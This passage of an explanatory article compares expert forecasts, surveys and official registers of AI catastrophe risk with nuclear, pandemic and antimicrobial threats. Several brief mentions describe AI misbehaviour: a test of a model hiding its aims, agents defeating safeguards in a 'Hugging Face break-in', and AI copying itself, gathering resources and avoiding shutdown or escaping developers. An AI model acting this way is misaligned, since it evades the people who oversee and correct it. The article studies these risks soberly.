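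Simon Goldstein, a researcher at the Australian Catholic University who had signed the statement, replied that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that AI was "completely unregulated". He asked whether people would let private companies develop super viruses for profit without government oversight. This argument from neglectedness could justify more work on AI even if nuclear war were the larger danger, but it becomes weaker as governments regulate AI.

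### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Miller also thought that warnings about extinction distracted people from what AI was already doing. Information Age gives the example of Robodebt, an illegal Australian scheme that used a simple algorithm to demand money from welfare recipients. It caused great harm even though no computer had escaped human control. The linguist Emily Bender accused AI companies of stoking fears of dangerous AI to draw attention away from their use of other people's data, their energy consumption and the biases in their products. In 2021, she and three colleagues, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had warned that language models could entrench prejudice and spread misinformation.

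If the distraction claim is right, reading about extinction should make people worry less about bias or misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments. The researchers recruited more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research network.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to groups that saw different news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, others described its immediate effects on society, and others its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about each kind of risk. Because the assignment was random, they could attribute differences between the groups to the headlines.

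Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

The researchers had no obvious wish to defend the warnings. Hoes called them "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, whose author accepts her finding but objects to the phrase.

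The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't distract people from other AI problems, but they can't show what happens in parliaments or newspapers. A voter can worry about extinction and biased algorithms at the same time, but a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose what goes into it. Critics who fear that extinction risk will take up legislators' time and researchers' funding could therefore still be right. Testing this would require tracking laws, budgets and news coverage over several years.

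### How Britain scores its risks

Official lists also include AI alongside pandemics and war, but usually to help people plan for emergencies. Britain's National Risk Register, which the government updated in July 2026, includes 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

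They then score how likely that scenario is:

| Likelihood score | Chance that the scenario happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | more than 25% |

The chance covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because these threats change faster. Two risks with the same score may therefore not be equally likely over the same period. An attack with a 5% chance of happening in any two-year period has about a 12% chance of happening in five years.

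Impact is also scored from 1 to 5, based on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and international order. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. In the reasonable worst case, half the population falls ill. A nationwide power failure also scores 5 for impact but is less likely.

The government does not score AI or antimicrobial resistance because it treats both as "chronic" risks, long-term problems that gradually damage the economy, security or people's way of life. Its scoring system is for "acute" risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response.

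The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers 26 of these long-term problems but does not score their probability or impact, because officials thought such estimates work less well for lasting problems that affect many parts of society at once. Instead, they reviewed research, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the risks affect each other.

The entry on resistance has much firmer numbers than the entry on AI. It gives an estimate of worldwide deaths and reports that severe resistant infections in England rose by 6.6% between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 58,000. It also reports a 59% fall in antimicrobial use in British livestock since 2014. The AI entry describes biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and an arms race, and notes that AI might help someone design a biological weapon. It includes no scenario in which people lose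 control of AI.

Britain therefore groups AI with antimicrobial resistance, but it doesn't rank either above the other. The grouping suits resistance, which has spread over decades, and would suit a slow transfer of decisions to AI systems. It would not suit an AI that rapidly improved itself and escaped its developers, because that would be an emergency.

Officials also consider how chronic risks make acute ones worse. Resistance can make a pandemic deadlier, because patients catch other infections that drugs no longer cure. The UK Health Security Agency's 2026 assessment of health threats similarly ranked respiratory infections that could cause a pandemic first, and treated resistance as something that affects how severe several threats would be for Britain. AI can likewise make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Treating AI as something that worsens other threats works well for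 misuse, but a misaligned AGI could be dangerous even without an attacker or epidemic.

The British government does consider that danger elsewhere. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered that AI was already on the register as a chronic risk, and that the technology department covered such scenarios in a separate AI risk register. The government also leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public register. The public documents are therefore a poor guide to how much officials worry about AGI.

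### Why a reasonable worst case can miss AGI

Planners who leave out unlikely extremes may leave out most of the expected loss. Here is an invented hazard, with its chances over five years:

| Version of the hazard | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable worst case | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Extreme that planners leave out | 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 |

The extreme version accounts for 99% of the expected deaths, but the register would describe only the version that kills 1,000. If AGI is dangerous mainly because of a small chance of an enormous loss, a list of reasonable worst cases will leave out most of the danger.

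An impact scale that stops at 5 causes a similar problem, because human extinction could score no higher than a nationwide power failure, from which a country would recover.

The register also looks only five years ahead. The expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, so most of the danger its members might foresee would come after that period. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 would expect much of the danger within the five years.

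Planners also learn from recent disasters. The 2026 edition draws on a worldwide IT failure in July 2024 and the 2025 power cuts in Spain and Portugal. These are sensible sources for a list of emergencies, but nobody has experienced a disaster caused by AGI.

The register can still serve its main users, who need to know how many generators a hospital should have or how to deliver water after a pipe bursts. This kind of planning doesn't apply to human extinction, because there would be no recovery to plan. But AGI's absence from the scores doesn't mean officials have judged the risk to be small.

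Adding AGI to Britain's public risk register might not achieve much. Pandemic influenza had been on the register since 2008, but the country was still badly prepared in 2020. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release for the 2023 statement that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19".

### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, surveyed 1,302 people in business, universities, governments and other organisations for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). In August and September 2025, they rated the likely impact of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over the next two years and the next ten. The Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

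| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 4th | 1st |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |
| Armed conflict involving states | 5th | 12th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |
| Infectious diseases, including antimicrobial resistance | 27th | 22nd |

AI rises further between the two lists than any other risk. It also ranks well above nuclear weapons and infectious diseases over ten years, so the table seems to support the view that AI is the greater danger.

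However, the AI category is much broader than the one for infectious diseases. "Adverse outcomes of AI" covers any negative consequence for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so someone who expects many office workers to lose their jobs could give it a high score. The infectious disease category requires widespread loss of life as well as economic disruption. The Forum's chapter on AI is mostly about unemployment, loss of purpose and military mistakes, although it calls loss of control to AI "the ultimate threat to societies". The fifth-place ranking doesn't show how many respondents had loss of control in mind.

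Respondents also gave one score for severity, with no separate score for probability. Suppose two people agree that nuclear war would be terrible but is unlikely in the next ten years. One gives it a 7 because it would be terrible, and the other gives it a 2 because it is unlikely. Their average, 4.5, measures neither severity nor probability. Nuclear weapons may rank so low partly because some respondents gave them low scores for being unlikely.

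The categories also overlap. The Forum suggests that respondents ranked AI 30th among risks for the next two years partly because they counted its effects under other risks, such as misinformation and armed conflict. A fake video made with AI could count as misinformation, an adverse outcome of AI or both. Antibiotic resistance is even harder to identify in the list, because it is only one part of the infectious diseases category.

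The ranking is therefore useful evidence of what leaders worry about and when they expect it to become serious. A health minister can't use it to judge whether AGI or antibiotic resistance will kill more people. The British register gives clearer probabilities, but only for the risks it scores.

### The warnings and politics of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of working there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first main stage of training a large model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. He added that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10%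 chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called the figure his personal estimate and reported that he considered current models low-risk.

If Hubinger's figure is right, the expected death toll from AI within ten years is at least 800 million, about twenty times the number of deaths researchers forecast from antibiotic resistance by 2050. Hinton has given a similar figure, but he told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", Axios reports.

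Coxon and Hubinger have both seen more of how AI companies work than most of their critics. Coxon also gave up his job, which suggests he meant what he wrote, but neither fact makes their forecasts reliable. People who already fear extinction are probably more likely to choose safety research, so safety researchers' estimates may be higher than those of other experts with the same evidence.

Readers would learn more from what Coxon and Hubinger saw than from how worried they are. Other researchers can repeat a published test in which a model hides its aims, or fails to, and change their minds based on the results. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence of this kind, because OpenAI described what its agents did and why its safeguards failed.

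President Trump's position changed quickly that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

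These remarks are evidence about politics. The president's shift between September and November, from calling the danger a hoax to taking it more seriously, did not change how dangerous AI was. The public was already concerned in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

Politics can still affect the risk by changing what companies have to do. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters.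 Meta agreed although its leaders had not signed the 2023 statement; a company can accept an audit without agreeing that AI might cause extinction.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The accord could make AI safer if the standards are strict and the auditors can examine unreleased models, test whether monitoring is switched on and publish what they find. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company may be able to ignore findings it dislikes.

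## Forecasting studies that compare AI with nuclear war and pandemics

The 2023 statement and the official risk lists put AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics but don't give comparable probabilities for the three. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, has asked forecasters for those probabilities. It first did so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate change or threats to humanity in general.

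Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction, so the tournament's organisers spent about six months on definitions, according to Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe, because even the Black Death took decades to kill about a fifth of humanity.

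### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later moved into mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments. They could change their forecasts throughout.

Organisers usually reward forecasters for accuracy, but forecasters would have to wait until 2100 for some prizes, and no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and scored higher for coming close. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

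Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who think carefully about a question can also predict what other careful people will conclude. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, warns against reading too much into this. Superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

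### What the participants forecast

The table gives median forecasts for the period to 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that subject, except in the last row, which covers experts of all kinds.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
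| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Forecasters expected a nuclear war to hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest and to spare remote islands and the Arctic. Alexander suggests they ranked AI first for extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

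Experts rated AI the most likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction. This ranking compares AI specialists' forecasts about AI with nuclear specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons, and people may choose a field because they already fear its subject. The evidence for that is mixed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, nuclear specialists and experts from other fields both put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, but the specialists' median for extinction was 0.55%, compared with 0.19% for the other experts.

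Some of the numbers come from very few people. Only 13 nuclear specialists gave final forecasts. The organisers kept the gravest questions about pathogens out of the team discussions, in case someone wrote down a dangerous idea, and asked them in separate surveys. Only seven disease specialists completed the last of these surveys, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The experts' 1% forecast for extinction by an engineered pathogen is therefore the median of seven answers.

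The two groups agreed most about the risk of catastrophe from natural pathogens, the hazard with the longest history. Forecasters had centuries of epidemics to work from. Most teams estimated that a pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity in about 0.3% of years, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance of it happening by 2100. They then lowered their forecasts because medicine has improved. The median forecasts for a natural pathogen with this smaller death toll were 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among disease specialists.

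Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years and have never caused a catastrophe by the tournament's definition. Some forecasters therefore started from a base rate of zero, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. One team noted that this choice could change the answer tenfold. Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the planet and ruins harvests.

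Forecasters have no past cases of AGI to draw on. The experts gave a nuclear catastrophe twice the probability that the superforecasters did, and an AI catastrophe nearly six times the probability.

### Why few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The organisers had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgement, and the two groups would move closer together.

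Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially when forecasting dates so distant that they didn't risk embarrassment if they were wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation, but also with an honest belief that AI is fairly safe now and will become dangerous later.

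Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He met only a small fraction of the participants, but many of them thought recent AI progress was hype, and none had substantial expertise in machine learning. His main success was with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

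One reader points out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant thought written comment threads were a poor way to argue about such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

The experts weren't typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and their movement has long taken the risk of human extinction seriously. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

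### A follow-up with 22 people who disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and AI as the only subject. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

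They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. That definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI.

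Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

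The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

Different expectations about the next few years explain only a little of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but would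 still be far below the other group.

The groups disagreed much more about the longer term. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond to the danger.

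The two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The sceptics' date of 2450 resembles Ng's "hundreds of years", but most of them disagreed with him that the danger was too remote to matter, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

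The two groups made these forecasts from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before predicting that it would suddenly end. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. Both approaches are reasonable in some circumstances. The sceptics' approach will avoid many false alarms but may recognise a new danger late.

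### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

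| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology, which weakens the case for trusting the AI experts more on the basis of these forecasts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts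 seem to have been more optimistic about new technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. These simple predictions did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

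The institute had hoped to use participants' short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no meaningful relationship between that accuracy and their long-run forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate quarter.

Forecasters need a view about how fast AI is improving to predict its score on a mathematics test. To predict a catastrophe, they also need to judge what a very capable AI would try to do and whether people could stop it, and none of the resolved questions tested those judgments. In the 2023 follow-up, the two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming, but their estimates of the probability that it would end in disaster still differed by a factor of more than 100.

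Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either, unless the catastrophe happens. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and AI experts 0.35%. Suppose someone thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, and 2030 ends without a catastrophe. The superforecasters had given that a 99.99% chance and the experts 99.65%, so the probability that the superforecasters are right becomes:

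0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9965) = about 50.1%

Even a century without a catastrophe would raise it only to about 53%, because the experts also thought that outcome was much more likely than a catastrophe.

Earlier evidence will come from a question due in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about timing, and some of their risk estimates should rise. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who answered gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, while their median forecast for extinction from AI in the tournament itself had been 0.225%. The AI experts who answered gave 6%, up from 2% in the tournament. So an early AGI would probably make both groups more worried without resolving their disagreement.

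### The 2026 forecasts

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, while LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey also asked people to assume a particular speed of AI progress, to get around the disagreement about it. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

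The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related global catastrophe:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so a 5% chance of one by 2050 means at least 40 million expected deaths. Naghavi and colleagues forecast about the same number, 39 million, from antibiotic resistance over almost the same period. A 1% chance means at least 8 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only people now alive could therefore put either problem first, depending on how fast they expect AI to improve and how far above 800 million they expect the death toll to be.

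The two columns are closer to a comparison of early and late AGI than to a comparison of worlds with and without it. The scenarios describe 2030, and AI could improve slowly until then and still reach AGI in the 2040s. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, so the slow column probably includes considerable danger from AGI arriving later. Experts on both sides said early AGI would be worse because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

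Most of the panel expected smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected AI to introduce errors into critical infrastructure or to help with a cyberattack.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can vary enormously with the definition of a catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026) describes another survey, in which experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts thought that, without action to reduce them, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, far above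 LEAP's 1% for 2030. For comparison with the $100 billion threshold, LEAP's experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 alone if AI progress is rapid.

### How likely is rapid progress?

Combining LEAP's two columns into a single forecast requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. If only the two scenarios were possible and the rapid one had a 10% chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. If each had a 50% chance, the risk would be 6%.

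The panel seemed to have supplied this number in 2025, when the institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to the question's wording. Panel members had to say which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid, would best match reality, so the rapid scenario could be the best match without all of it coming true. Similarly, 6 feet is a closer match than 5 feet 6 for a person who is 5 feet 11.

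A second, more serious objection is that the survey asked for expected vote shares rather than probabilities: experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Likewise, an expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" might be almost certain that most would choose something else.

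The institute uses questions of this kind because it can check the answers and reward good ones. It accepted that the report had been unclear and changed it to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The criticism doesn't affect the forecasts of catastrophe in the ninth survey, which asked for probabilities directly. But because the 23% is an expected share of the panel, multiplying those forecasts by it wouldn't give the panel's overall estimate of the risk.

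### When one catastrophe has several causes

LEAP also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the total risk by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated AI's share of that risk by dividing each person's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes. The median share among experts was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

These percentages depend on how people classify a disaster that involves both AI and something else, such as terrorists using AI to design a vir, or a general launching nuclear missiles because of a faulty AI warning system. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others considered war and disease substantial risks in their own right.

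The tournament had the same difficulty, since a nuclear war that an AI started could count under both AI and nuclear weapons. The experts' forecasts for separate causes add up to nearly 24%, more than their 20% for all causes together. Overlap might explain this, although the forecasts also came from different groups of specialists, whose medians needn't add up. A disaster can also fit none of the questions. Williams suggests that some experts were thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen itself, which the questions about terrorists and governments may not have covered.

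The distinction between attributable and associated deaths from antibiotic resistance is useful here. Take an invented century in which the total chance of a catastrophe is 10%:

| Type of catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 2% |
| Nuclear war or pandemic without AI | 4% |
| Nuclear war or pandemic in which AI plays a part | 4% |

AI is associated with 6 of the 10 percentage points, or 60% of the risk. Suppose a quarter of the catastrophes in the last row would have happened anyway, because the terrorists would have succeeded without AI. Then only 5 points, or 50%, are attributable to AI. Counting only what AI does alone gives 20%. All three figures are based on the same estimates of what might happen and how likely it is.

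The attributable figure is the most useful for choosing a remedy because it shows how much risk would remain if AI were perfectly safe. But it doesn't account for catastrophes AI could prevent, for instance by helping scientists make a vaccine in time. LEAP's figures give a rough idea of whether experts expect much of this benefit. In the rapid scenario, subtracting the 10% attributed to AI from the 15% total leaves about 5 percentage points for all other causes. In the slow scenario, if the 2% attributed to AI is about 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. This arithmetic with medians is crude, but it gives no sign that experts expect rapid AI progress to make war and disease much less dangerous.

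### Very small probabilities

Karger admits that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Most research on forecasting has used questions whose true probability is between about 20% and 80%. Forecasters who give many events a 60% chance can check how often those events happened and improve, but they don't get that practice with events that have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

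The institute also surveyed college graduates during the tournament. Their median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050, though the second period is more than three times as long. Many may have written 1% to mean "very unlikely". The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 was 0.001%, a thousand times lower.

The public's estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. He thought it probably affected the tournament's participants less, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could make a huge difference.

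This should affect comparisons between hazards less than the absolute numbers, since participants gave percentages for every hazard. If all the estimates are ten times too high, AI and nuclear weapons still rank in the same order. Comparing AI with antibiotic resistance is harder because researchers estimate deaths from resistance using hospital records, so a tenfold error in the AI forecasts would change only the AI figure.

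## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than forecasting studies, which pay small panels to think about the future at length, but they usually take only a few minutes of each person's time. The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run several times since 2016. In the 2023 round, 2,778 AI researchers took part, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

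Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people, offered each $50 to respond, and got responses from 15%. They described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", because mentioning extinction might have attracted people who already feared it.

The 2023 survey results are out of date. The researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but by 2026 AI had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey still listed the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon" in October 2025.

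### Four questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. They also asked everyone a broader question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Will advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 47% |
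| Will they do so within 100 years? | 5% | 41% |
| Will people's inability to control AI cause it? | 10% | 51% |
| If high-level machine intelligence exists, will its effects be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 5% | 38% |

The first question drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, for example, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, and the three highest answers would make up 86% of the sum of all ten.

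The real answers were just as scattered. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The researchers had not agreed on a 5% chance of extinction, though headlines reported that figure as their view.

The mean estimate is three times the median. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the high answers might be correct, but someone who suspects that the most extreme answers are careless might prefer the median.

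The wording of the question also affects the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question about control should have produced a lower median than the first question. Instead, its median was twice as high, possibly because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. But the medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of people who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, which could be due to chance, but it was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

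Adding a limit of 100 years to the question made little difference. Grey and Segerie give a mean of 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it. Either most of the worried researchers expected a disaster within that time or they paid little attention to the limit.

The mean for the broadest question was only 9%. This is odd, because that question assumed that very powerful AI would exist and also covered terrible outcomes other than extinction, both of which should have raised the answers. The format may explain the low figure, because respondents had to divide 100% between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and so had to think about how AI might go well.

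The wording of a question also affects the dates researchers give. When Grace and colleagues asked how long it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have an even chance of being feasible, the answers worked out to 17 years. When they asked other respondents how likely it was to be feasible by each of several future dates, the answers worked out to 34 years. The 69-year gap mentioned earlier between "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" comes from the same survey.

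Some respondents may have written 5% when they meant "almost impossible", as many members of the public seem to do. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that this explains the result. AI Impacts argues that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. But Grace acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. Multiplying it by 8 billion would therefore not give a valid estimate of expected deaths.

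### Who answered the survey?

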